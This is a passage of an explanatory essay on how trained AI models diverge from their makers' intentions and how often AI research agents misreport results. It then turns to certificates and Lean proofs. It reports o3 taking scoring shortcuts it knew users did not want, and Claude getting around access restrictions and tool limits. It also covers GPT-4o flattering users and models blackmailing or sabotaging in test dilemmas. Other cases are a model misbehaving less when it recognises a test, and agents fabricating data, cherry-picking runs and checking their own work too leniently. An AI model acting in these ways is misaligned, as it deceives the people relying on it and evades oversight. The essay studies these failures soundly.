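o3 did not seem confused about the task. When METR asked it ten times whether such a solution matched the user's intentions, it answered no every time. It probably learned to take shortcuts because its training rewarded high scores on automatically marked tasks, and some shortcuts earned high scores. This could happen without anyone at OpenAI intending it.

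More recent models still get around restrictions that their users meant to keep in place. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists cases in which Claude, the company's model, bypassed a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world effect. Not all of them are strictly reward hacking, since there may have been no score to gain, but in each case the model pursued its task in a way that people had tried to prevent.

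### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates a model. After some fine-tuning on good examples, the model writes several responses to a prompt, and a combination of reward signals rates them. Training then makes the higher-rated responses more likely. The signals include whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

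The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal makes up 20 percent of the total, the candid answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.66. At 30 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.69 to 0.68, and training then pushes the model towards flattery. A designer could find each signal sensible and not notice that the combination now favors flattery.

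OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, seemed to have combined to weaken the main signal that had kept flattery in check. The company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning to see the company release a model "that so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

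OpenAI did test the update. The automated test results generally looked good, and the small number of users in a trial seemed to like the model, but no test measured sycophancy. Some of the expert testers, who talk to each model before launch, said that this one felt slightly off, and OpenAI launched it anyway. The testers' judgment was more accurate than the metrics, although they had not identified the problem as sycophancy.

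### Can developers now specify what they want?

By September 2026 OpenAI's testing had improved, but its training still did not always produce what the company wanted. That month it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, adds that people had expected the model to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help.

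Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, sometimes blackmailed an engineer, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime to reach a goal in fictional dilemmas. The researchers think the main cause was that nearly all the examples of good behaviour used to train the Claude 4 models were conversations, while in the dilemmas the model was acting on its own with software tools.

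To correct this, Kutasov and colleagues trained the model on about 10,000 examples of similar dilemmas with the right response, but the average rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the responses also gave ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and to about 1 percent with nearly three times as much data. But this kind of direct training mostly improved the behaviour that the test measured, and did little for the model's behaviour in a separate set of audits.

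The researchers got the same improvement from a dataset less than a twenty-eighth of the size, in which a user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice. That training also carried over to the audits. But when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate went back up to 19 percent. So developers can sometimes train in a disposition that reaches well beyond the examples, though these researchers learned which dataset would do it by trying several.

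Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, report more encouraging results on failures that a benchmark can measure. AI agents devised training methods that reduced ten of these failures, and the improvement held up on a benchmark the agents had not trained against. The general picture is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, says that alignment training (training to make a model behave as its developers intend) "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

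### "It did what it was trained to do"

Someone who holds that programs only do what they are designed to do can reasonably reply that the model did what it was trained to do, and its makers chose the training. OpenAI chose to reward thumbs-up clicks, and Betley and colleagues deliberately trained a model on insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) similarly argues that scientists should explain the effect by the training data and how models generalise from it, and stop describing models as if they were people.

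The reply is right about causes. Training on secure code instead of insecure code removed the effect, and going back to the earlier version of GPT-4o removed the flattery. Nothing in these cases suggests that a model behaved independently of its training or that a computer deviated from its code.

But "trained to" can mean that the trainer aimed at a behaviour, as when a dog is trained to fetch, or only that the training caused it, as when a dog learns from its owner's habits to beg at the table. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to flatter people only in the second sense. The flattery went against the intention OpenAI had stated in its Model Spec. Anyone who makes this reply therefore gives up the claim that the output matches what the designer wanted.

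Saying that a model does what it was trained to do also doesn't help us predict how it will behave. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B twice on the same insecure code, with the same settings but different random seeds. One copy became clearly more misaligned than its twin trained on secure code, by about 2 points out of 10. For the other copy, the difference was about 1 point and not statistically significant. Both copies did what they were trained to do, so knowing this would not have helped anyone predict either result.

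A defender could correctly answer that the seed was part of the training and that, in principle, anyone who knew the seed, the code and the data could have worked out the result. But the only known way to work it out is to do the training. Turing's point about consequences applies here too, with a far longer calculation. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that developers "cannot meaningfully predict" harmful actions they never intended, because they don't understand their models' internal mechanisms.

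Designers may become better at predicting how training will change a model. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that a model's internal activity on the test questions, measured before the narrow fine-tuning, could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. Even if such methods become reliable, designers would still have to measure the model to make these predictions, because knowing what training they chose would not be enough.

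### Who is responsible?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people can justly be held responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour. The makers and operators of a learning machine can do neither, he argued, because its behaviour depends on what it has learned. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that no one can justly be held responsible for some of their actions.

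Deborah Johnson, who works on the ethics of technology, argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that whether such a responsibility gap exists depends on the practices people set up around the machines, not on the machines themselves. Engineers and companies decide whether to release a system they can't fully predict, and other people can hold them to account for that decision.

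Johnson's argument is stronger than Matthias's for a case like GPT-4o. Matthias's condition seems to require that someone could foresee the particular act, but people usually blame a careless driver without asking whether he could have foreseen which pedestrian he would hit. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o but had no test for it, and it launched the update even though some of its own testers were uneasy. It accepted afterwards that reading the users' feedback correctly was "ultimately our responsibility". A responsibility gap is more plausible where nobody had reason to suspect a problem. A company that fine-tuned a chatbot on sloppy code in 2024 could hardly have known that this might change the chatbot's answers about human beings. Now that the experiments have been published, a company doing the same has less of an excuse. The law can also require payment without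 blame, as it does in many places from the owner of a dog that bites.

So the defender can probably keep responsibility along with causation. Neither tells anyone whether a particular output is correct.

### Finding a fault and passing a test

When written code goes wrong, someone can usually find the faulty part, though in a large program the search can take weeks. The error in Ada Lovelace's table for the Bernoulli numbers is in the fourth operation, and swapping that operation's two columns corrects every later run. A learned model has no line of code that corresponds to flattery. OpenAI could say only that each of several changes "may have played a part", and it responded by restoring the whole earlier model. Researchers who look inside models can sometimes get closer to a cause. Reading a model's written reasoning is another way to investigate, but Lindsey notes that the newest models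 solve more problems without writing their reasoning out.

Repairs are also less certain. Anthropic nearly eliminated blackmail in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by training it on dilemmas similar to the test. Kutasov and colleagues report that the model still misbehaved much more often than its successor, Claude Opus 4.5, in situations very different from those dilemmas.

This limits what a test can show about a learned model. Passing a test never proves that a program is free of bugs, but with written code a tester can read the rule and see which cases it treats alike. The rule that discards every message containing "click" treats a message about cameras the same as one about prizes, so a tester doesn't need to try both. With a learned model, the tester usually has only the test results, which are good evidence about new cases from the same source as the test cases and weaker evidence about other cases.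 Filters A and B would both score 100 percent on any amount of mail like the training mail, but one of them would throw away the charity's appeal.

A model may behave differently because it is being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0 percent of the time on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When researchers suppressed part of the internal activity associated with that recognition and reran the tests, the rate was about 8 percent.

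## How often are research reports written by AI wrong, and in what ways?

A learned model's test results are only weak evidence of how it will perform on work unlike the test. To find out how reliable research agents are, people have to give them whole projects and check the papers they write. Several groups have done this since 2025, and most of the errors they found fall into four kinds. The hypothetical spam study can illustrate all four. Suppose the agent's paper reports that the filter using word pairs threw away only 6 of the 1,000 innocent test messages.

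| Error | Where the 6 comes from |
|---|---|
| Invented | Nowhere. No run produced it. |
| Misattributed | The agent's files, but it is the result on the validation messages, not the test messages. |
| Selected | The best of twelve versions. The paper leaves out the other eleven. |
| Answer to another question | A sound test of a filter that catches less spam than its rival. The company wanted one that catches as much. |

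A paper can contain several of these errors at once, and some are easier to find than others. Searching the agent's files for the 6 could expose the invented result but none of the other errors.

### Nine agents and fifteen open problems

The most detailed evidence comes from *Into the Unknown*, the benchmark in which agents write follow-up papers proposed by the scientists who wrote the originals. Lee and colleagues collected fifteen problems from ten scientists in fields such as plasma physics, quantum computing and materials science. About half are open questions, such as how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate. Others call for a method that beats an existing one. Nine agents attempted every problem, producing 135 papers. Each agent had the original paper with its code and data, internet access, no time limit, and a full list of the conditions the new paper had to meet.

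The papers then faced three gates, each with its own criteria:

- Integrity is about whether a reader can believe the paper. For example, the numbers have to match the logs, and the method in the paper has to match the code. Twenty-one of the 135 papers passed.
- Completeness covers the material that has to come with the paper, such as a plan with a time stamp from before the tests and a log for each random seed. One paper passed.
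- Sufficiency is the scientist's own standard of success. One scientist wanted a better way to choose the next measurement in an automated experiment. For the best rating, the new method had to match two existing ones with at most half the measurements, on at least four of five test problems. No paper passed this gate on any of the fifteen problems.

None of the 135 papers passed all three gates, but a paper could fail without being wrong. An agent that tried a promising method, found that it didn't work and reported this accurately would fail the sufficiency gate. Nobody had carried out these follow-ups before, and nobody knows whether a fully successful paper was possible. The integrity gate is the one that bears on whether to believe a paper, and 114 papers failed it.

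Lee and colleagues sorted the failures into overlapping categories. In 90 papers the text did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the paper claimed work that the agent had not completed. Some of the discrepancies are small. In typical examples from *Beyond fabrication*, which re-analysed the same papers, one paper claimed 400 rounds of training where the logs recorded 320, and another claimed ten random seeds where the agent had run nine.

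### What a rule of no failures does to the pass rate

A paper fails if it misses a single integrity criterion. The 135 papers had 2,376 criteria in total, or about 18 each, and met 80 percent of them. If the failures had fallen at random, each paper would have had about a 2 percent chance ($0.8^{18}$) of meeting all 18, and two or three papers would have passed. In fact, 21 passed, because the failures clustered in the weaker agents' papers.

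Even a very good agent fails some papers under this rule. The one built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra met 97.8 percent of its criteria. If failures were random, a paper with 18 criteria would have a $0.978^{18}$, or about 67 percent, chance of meeting them all at that rate. The agent passed on 11 of its 15 papers. The other passes came from GPT-5.6 Sol, with six, and Claude Opus 5.5, with four.

Lee and colleagues also tried a softer rule that required a paper to meet at least 90 percent of the criteria. With 18 criteria, a paper could fail only one. The number of passing papers rose from 21 to 31, all still from the same three agents. The other six agents failed between a third and nearly half of their integrity criteria, so the strictness of the rule cannot explain why none of their papers passed.

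The choice of judge matters more, because GPT-6 Astra applied the criteria and also powered the best of the nine agents. The scientists who had set the problems read some of the papers, and the judge's verdicts matched all 41 points they made about whether a paper had achieved its aim. But this comparison covers only scientific success, so it doesn't show how well the judge recognises a dishonest paper.

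GPT-6 Astra's integrity grades can be compared only with those of a second AI judge. *Beyond fabrication* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 regraded 30 of the papers for integrity, using the same criteria, and passed 12 where GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. Claude passed seven papers that GPT-6 Astra had failed, and failed one that GPT-6 Astra had passed. No person checked the disputed criteria to settle which judge was right. Both judges ranked the agents in the same order by origin, with OpenAI's first, Anthropic's second and the open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) last. Thirty papers are too few to say how many of the 135 Claude would have passed, but it still failed 18 of the 30. Most of these papers probably misreported something, but 84 percent is not reliable as the exact share.

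### Real numbers in the wrong place

Failed integrity checks seem to reflect mismatches between the paper and the code, or numbers that can't be traced to their source, more often than overt cheating. Agents failed criteria about whether the paper matches the code 52 percent of the time, and those about tracing numbers to their source 38 percent of the time. They failed criteria meant to catch overt cheating, such as typing a result straight into the code, about 1 percent of the time.

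*Beyond fabrication* labelled 256 individual numbers from 18 papers by hand to see what was wrong with them. Forty-five were settings rather than results. Of the other 211, 158 came from the result that the paper described, 47 came from somewhere else in the agent's files, and 6 had no source in those files. The sample had a higher share of easily traced numbers than a typical paper does. After correcting for this, the study estimated that 81 percent of the unsupported numbers were real but belonged to another run, metric or experiment. The six without a source may not have been invented, since an agent could have quoted a number from an earlier paper, or worked one out while writing and never saved it.

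One of the misattributed numbers would pass a simple search of the agent's files. The agent's paper gave a fidelity of 0.9992 for its proposed method. (Fidelity measures how closely a quantum state matches the intended one, and 1 is perfect.) Searching the files for 0.9992 finds an entry called `final_fid` with the value 0.99920, which appears to support the claim. But the entry comes from the run of the baseline, the existing method that the paper uses for comparison. To catch the error, someone would have to check which run the file came from.

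Agents mislabeled other numbers in similar ways. They reported a standard deviation as an average, or one seed's result as the average over three seeds. One agent gave 1.57 as a measure of how many extra operations a method needed, but that number appeared only in a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds.

Checking reported numbers by searching for them in the agents' files passed between 87 and 95 percent of the unsupported numbers, because the files contain so many numbers that almost any value appears somewhere. When the researchers changed the last digits of reported numbers to make them certainly wrong, the search still found 88 percent of the altered values.

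They therefore wrote a checker, an ordinary program without a learned model, that compares words as well as numbers. For each number in the paper it takes the set $C$ of words around it. For each matching number in the result files it takes the set $E$ of words attached to it there, such as the names of the file and the column. The match gets the score

$$s = \frac{|C \cap E|}{\sqrt{|C \cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}$$

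where the top of the fraction counts the words in both sets and $|C \cup E|$ counts the words in either. Say a number has nine words around it in the paper. An entry with four words, three of them in common, scores $3/(\sqrt{10}\sqrt{9})$, or about 0.32. An entry with five words, only one of them in common, scores about 0.09. The program requires at least 0.12. It then repeats the comparison with ten slightly different numbers and certifies the original only if none of them scores as well, which guards against coincidence.

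One paper gave a half-chain entropy of 0.8749 bits. The files contained 0.87487 under the name `half_chain_entropy_bits`, a match that scored 0.38, and the program certified the number. Another paper reported 0.1000 as the result for an encoder. That number appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a training setting that scored 0.11, so the program did not certify it. The people labelling the numbers had also judged it misattributed.

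The checker certified 85 of the 211 numbers, and 78 of those were right, a precision of 92 percent. But it can certify only about 23 percent of the results in a paper. On papers that were not used to develop it, 19 of the 31 uncertified numbers came from the right source, so a missing certificate is a reason to look more closely at a number, not evidence that it is wrong. A language model with the same information accepted nearly all the sound numbers, but also 19 of the 47 misattributed ones.

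These results also limit what can be concluded from a pass at the integrity gate. The AI judge had two or three criteria per paper for tracing numbers, while the 99 papers that the checker could process contained almost 150 checkable numbers each. Claude Opus 5.5 did well on the judge's criteria, but the checker certified only 14 percent of the numbers in its papers, compared with 63 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus may report its headline results correctly and be careless with the rest, but the researchers treat this as a hypothesis because nobody has labelled enough of its numbers by hand.

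They see misattribution mainly as poor record-keeping, and recommend that agents insert numbers into a paper directly from the result files. That would probably prevent many of these errors, but carelessness may not explain all of them. Careless errors should hurt an agent's own method about as often as they help it, so it would be useful to count how many of the misplaced numbers do each. Whatever the cause, a reader who relies on the 0.9992 is misled, because the result files don't support that figure for the proposed method.

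### The best of many runs

In May 2026 *Science* ran a news story about two research agents, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. The Chinese version, *AI科研智能体违反科研诚信准则* (Jones, 2026), reported that both had fabricated data and p-hacked, which means running an experiment many times and reporting only the best result. The story was based on a study by Luo and colleagues, which gives more specific findings.

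Luo and colleagues tested for p-hacking by changing the scores the systems saw. They took five experiments from each of 20 research projects, and at first the experiments ranked in the same order on the training, validation and test data. Then they reversed the test scores and left everything else alone, so that the best experiment on the validation data now had the worst test score. A system that follows the usual precaution of choosing by validation results would make the same choice as before. The table gives the share of 200 trials in which each system picked the experiment with the best validation results, and the share in which it picked the one with the worst.

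| System and experiment picked | Original scores | Test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory, best | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory, worst | 1% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2, best | 82% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2, worst | 0% | 49% |

The test scores clearly influenced both systems' choices, and they influenced The AI Scientist v2's much more. Part of the cause is an ordinary design choice that people made when writing the software. In both systems, the step that picks the winner can see the test scores, but a developer could withhold them until the choice is final.

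Selection can also happen before any experiment. The researchers offered the systems 20 datasets of varying difficulty under meaningless names. When The AI Scientist v2 was given earlier methods' scores on each dataset, 47 percent of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18 percent without the scores. In 82 percent of the runs in which Agent Laboratory made a choice, it took the first four datasets on the list, whatever they were. That is a poor way to choose, but it doesn't systematically make the results look better.

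The study used 2025 systems, one of which wrote its code with the small model o3-mini, so the percentages may not hold for current agents. But the practice has continued. In InnovationEval, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI, recent models had to find a training technique as good as one from a human-written paper they had never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the models' best attempts achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

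The agents' own reports were more favorable. According to the summary in *Beyond fabrication*, the agents made many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best one for each dataset, and mentioned this only in passing or not at all. Their transcripts show they knew they were doing this. Little of the claimed improvement remained after Epoch removed the selection that its rules did not allow.

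As with the twelve spam filters, picking the best of many runs can produce an apparent gain even if the runs differ only by luck. An agent that does this on every dataset will seem to have found an improvement that works on all of them. Each number will match its log, so a checker that traces numbers to their runs would pass them all.

### Invented data and invented references

The accusation that Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 fabricated data is based on a different experiment. Luo and colleagues tested whether the systems peek at the test answers. They made up a task in which a hidden rule accepts or rejects strings of coloured shapes, then randomly flipped 20 or 30 percent of the answers in the test data. Even a system that worked out the rule perfectly should then score only about 80 or 70 percent, so a score well above that would suggest it had peeked.

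The AI Scientist v2 reported scores of 100 percent in three of its 20 runs and 97 percent in another. It had used only part of the data or generated its own, rather than looking at the answers. The researchers found such changes to the data in five of the 20 runs of The AI Scientist v2 and two of the 20 runs of Agent Laboratory. The log of one Agent Laboratory run lists saving time as the reason. Both Agent Laboratory papers and some of those by The AI Scientist v2 failed to mention the change.

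It is fair to call data fabricated when an agent generated the dataset and passed it off as the one it received. The code did run, however, and the reported scores came from running it on that dataset. In most of these cases, one sentence disclosing the substitution would have made the report an accurate account of a weaker experiment.

A reader of the paper is unlikely to notice that the sentence is missing. Luo and colleagues gave an AI auditor a set of projects, half of which contained one of four faults, including selection by test results and leaked test data. The auditor was right 51 percent of the time when it had only the paper, which is about chance, and 74 percent of the time when it also had the logs and code.

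Older work reports higher rates of fabrication. In 2025, the benchmark MLR-Bench found fabricated or invalidated results in roughly 80 percent of its tasks for coding agents, according to Lee and colleagues. This figure combines made-up results with real ones that a mistake made invalid, and the models are out of date, so it is mainly of historical interest.

Outside such tests, invention is easiest to count in lists of references, because a cited paper either exists or does not. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers for a letter in *The Lancet*. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the share of papers that cited at least one nonexistent work:

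| Period | Papers with an invented reference | Per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | 3.5 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 22 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 36 |

The share of fake references in published biomedical papers has risen about tenfold, from a very low level. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports 4,046 probable fakes among 97.1 million references, or one in 24,000.

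The audit cannot show whether chatbots caused the whole rise, although the timing fits, because it examined the papers' references and not how people had written the papers. According to Practical Neurology, Topaz and colleagues consider three causes possible: paper mills (businesses that produce fake papers for sale), deliberate misconduct, and uncritical use of AI tools. These causes can overlap, since a paper mill can use a chatbot. Better detection would not explain the rise, because the researchers applied the same method to every year.

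The true rate may well be higher. The audit left out the 23 percent of references that had no PubMed identifier, a number that the main database of biomedical papers gives to each entry (HealthDay, 2026). A work that doesn't exist has no identifier of its own, so many invented references may have been in that group. The researchers also estimated how many of the references they flagged were really fake, but not how many fakes they missed.

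None of this gives an error rate for research agents. The audit covers published papers, most of them presumably written by people, and it checks for one kind of error.

### Answers to a different question

An agent can also report its work accurately without having done what the scientist wanted. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs to see why the papers fell short. In 21 of them, the agent reduced the task without permission by running fewer experiments, choosing an easier comparison or narrowing the aim. In 34, the agent noticed that it had not met a requirement, but reported the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution instead of fixing the problem.

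The most common fault, in 58 of the 64 runs, was an agent checking its own work too leniently. For example, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings each, but the program it wrote to launch the experiments included these families at only one setting. It then wrote a second program to confirm that every experiment had finished, and copied the list of experiments from the first. The check showed 41 of 41 experiments complete, although four experiments from the plan had never run. Rerunning the check would not have revealed the omission, but comparing the list with the original plan would have.

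Changing the measure has the same effect as changing the experiment. In another test, Luo and colleagues specified two ways of scoring a method and recorded which ones the systems used. In 16 of 40 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported neither, and instead used standard measures or ones it had made up. Those numbers may have been correct, but they left the original question unanswered.

The problem is hardest when no one has spelled out the conditions in advance. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet published. They gave each question to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who had written the original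 papers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would a conference submission. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

The agent did all the engineering without help, and its first ideas closely resembled those of the human researchers. It then tested the ideas on small datasets it had picked by hand or generated, got negative results, and presented these as findings. A small experiment that shows no effect is weak evidence that there is none, so the agent answered a much narrower question in its papers than it claimed to. It also gave up its most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, and finished each project with more than half of its model budget unspent. AI reviewers criticised its drafts over dozens of rounds and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, but the agent mostly responded by adding caveats.

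Two papers are too few to estimate a failure rate. The reviewers may also have been harsher because they knew an AI had written the papers and because they had answered the same questions in their own way. But the scores were low enough that a small bias would not have changed the verdict. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different scaffolding led to nearly all the same problems.

### How far the rates carry over to other work

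Most of these studies chose open problems, and agents probably do better on routine work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects, and judged the work by the standards they expect of people. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average. This score measures the overall quality of the work, not how often the models misreported what they had done. There is still no good estimate of how often agents do that when they run a standard analysis of a clean dataset.

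The rates are also changing quickly. None of the papers by Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5 passed the integrity gate of *Into the Unknown*, but four of the fifteen by Claude Opus 5.5 did. Among OpenAI's models, six papers by GPT-5.6 Sol passed, and eleven by GPT-6 Astra did. A newer model is likely to do better than these, but someone would have to test it to know.

Lee and colleagues did not put papers by human scientists through their gates, and this is the biggest gap in the evidence. Human papers contain reporting errors too, and a rule that fails a paper for claiming ten seeds instead of nine would surely fail some of them. The 114 failures therefore show that the AI papers need checking, but not that they need it more than human papers do.

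Researchers comparing models with experts have mostly measured skill. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models design better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly fail to choose better questions. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, recruited 24 experts in AI research for eight open-ended tasks. Each expert or model designed experiments, which the same coding agent ran, and interpreted the results. The best expert needed 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same result, although the uncertainty is wide (1.15 to 4.37).

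In that test, the coding agent reported the results and the score depended on how well the final method worked, so nobody had to rely on the model's own account of its experiments. In *Into the Unknown*, the same model wrote up its own experiments, and 11 of its 15 papers failed the integrity gate. Its skill at choosing experiments is a reason to expect good ideas from it, but the numbers in its papers still need checking.

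## When can a computer check a result instead of a person?

To check a number in an agent's paper, someone has to trace it back through code and logs. Other results don't need this because they come with a certificate, which is extra data that makes the answer quick to confirm. For example, the four fifth powers that refuted Euler's conjecture in 1966 were a certificate.

### Answers that are easy to confirm

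The French friar Marin Mersenne claimed in 1644 that $2^{67}-1$ was prime. In 1876 the mathematician Édouard Lucas proved him wrong by a method that did not produce any factors, and in 1903 Frank Nelson Cole found them:

$$2^{67}-1 = 193{,}707{,}721 \times 761{,}838{,}257{,}287$$

Anyone who tried the odd numbers in order would need about 97 million divisions to reach the smaller factor. Confirming the answer takes one multiplication, which is easiest in three parts:

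| Part | Product |
|---|---|
| 761,838,257,287 × 193,000,000 | 147,034,783,656,391,000,000 |
| 761,838,257,287 × 707,000 | 538,619,647,901,909,000 |
| 761,838,257,287 × 721 | 549,285,383,503,927 |
| Sum | 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 |

Doubling 1 sixty-seven times and subtracting 1 gives the same number, so $2^{67}-1$ is not prime. (The multiplication leaves open whether the two factors are themselves prime. That would take a certificate of its own.)

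The 2026 counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture works in the same way. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant at a point is, roughly, the factor by which the map stretches volume there. If it isn't zero, the map sends different points close to that one to different places. The conjecture, open since 1939, was that a map whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere has an inverse, so it sends any two different points to different places.

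On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a map that he had found with the company's model Fable. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, writes it out in full. It turns $(x, y, z)$ into $(u, v, w)$, where

$$\begin{aligned} u &= (1+xy)^3z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy) \\ v &= y + 3x(1+xy)^2z + 3xy^2(4+3xy) \\ w &= 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z \end{aligned}$$

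A checker has to confirm two facts, the first being that the determinant is −2 everywhere. Near $(0,0,0)$, products of variables are negligible, so the map is nearly $(z, y, 2x)$. This map swaps two coordinates, which gives the determinant its minus sign, and doubles one, which gives the 2. For other points, the checker has to multiply out the whole determinant and see that all terms except the −2 cancel. This is tedious by hand, but a computer algebra program does it immediately. The program uses exact fractions, so rounding errors can't make a slightly varying determinant look constant.

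The other fact is that two different points end up in the same place. The point $(0, 0, -\tfrac14)$ goes to $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$. For $(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$, both $1+xy$ and $4+3xy$ equal $-\tfrac12$, which gives

$$u = -\tfrac{13}{16}+\tfrac{9}{16} = -\tfrac14, \qquad v = -\tfrac32+\tfrac{39}{8}-\tfrac{27}{8} = 0, \qquad w = 2+\tfrac92-\tfrac{13}{2} = 0$$

The map therefore has no inverse, so the conjecture is false in three dimensions. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) extends the example to every higher dimension by leaving the extra coordinates unchanged. The two-dimensional case was still open when Tao wrote.

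Tao calls the verification extremely quick but thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the map. A determinant like this one could have 1,329 terms besides the constant, all of which have to vanish, while a typical polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. The check would give the same result if the map had come from a person, or from a model with a long record of invented results. The certificate didn't explain why the map worked. According to Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, other mathematicians supplied a geometric explanation within four days, and Gao used it to construct further counterexamples.

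Both examples show that something exists. The Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, is a claim about infinitely many numbers. One exception would refute it, but it can't be proved by confirming individual cases, however many there are. The certificate for such a claim is a proof, which a computer can easily check only if its author has spelled out every step.

### How a proof assistant works

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one that somebody has checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice a computer does the checking, using a proof assistant. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft, is the one mathematicians use most. A complete Lean theorem can be two lines long:

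```
theorem swap_sum (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a :=
  Nat.add_comm a b
```

The first line contains the theorem's name and formal statement: for any natural numbers $a$ and $b$, $a+b=b+a$. The second line is the proof, which applies `Nat.add_comm` to $a$ and $b$. `Nat.add_comm` is a theorem from Lean's library that covers any two natural numbers.

The kernel, a comparatively small program inside Lean, then works out what the proof establishes and compares that with the statement. Here the two match. If the second line were `Nat.add_comm b a`, the proof would establish $b+a=a+b$, and Lean would reject it, although most people would regard the two equations as the same. The kernel has also checked the library theorem's own proof, which starts from the definition of addition. Every Lean theorem goes back in this way to definitions and a few axioms.

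For more advanced mathematics, people build on Mathlib, a shared library with nearly 300,000 theorems, over 100,000 definitions and more than 700 contributors. Writing formal proofs used to be very slow. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI agents had written in 11 days.

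Because the kernel checks every step, nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof. Without this check, errors can get through, as happened in OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a broad range of results from an internal model, in 722 papers on 372 problems. About 45 percent of the papers came with Lean code. A day later OpenAI withdrew three papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. A kernel rejects a step with the wrong sign, so an attempt to formalise the argument would have failed at that step.

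According to Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), OpenAI had warned that some of the results without formal proofs "could have issues". Three withdrawals in one day can't be used to estimate the error rate, since nobody can read 722 research papers in a day.

It would be too simple to conclude that the papers with Lean code must be right. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explained why in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He set out four questions that people should answer before they rely on a Lean proof, especially one that an AI system wrote:

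1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement?
4. Could it rely on a bug in the kernel?

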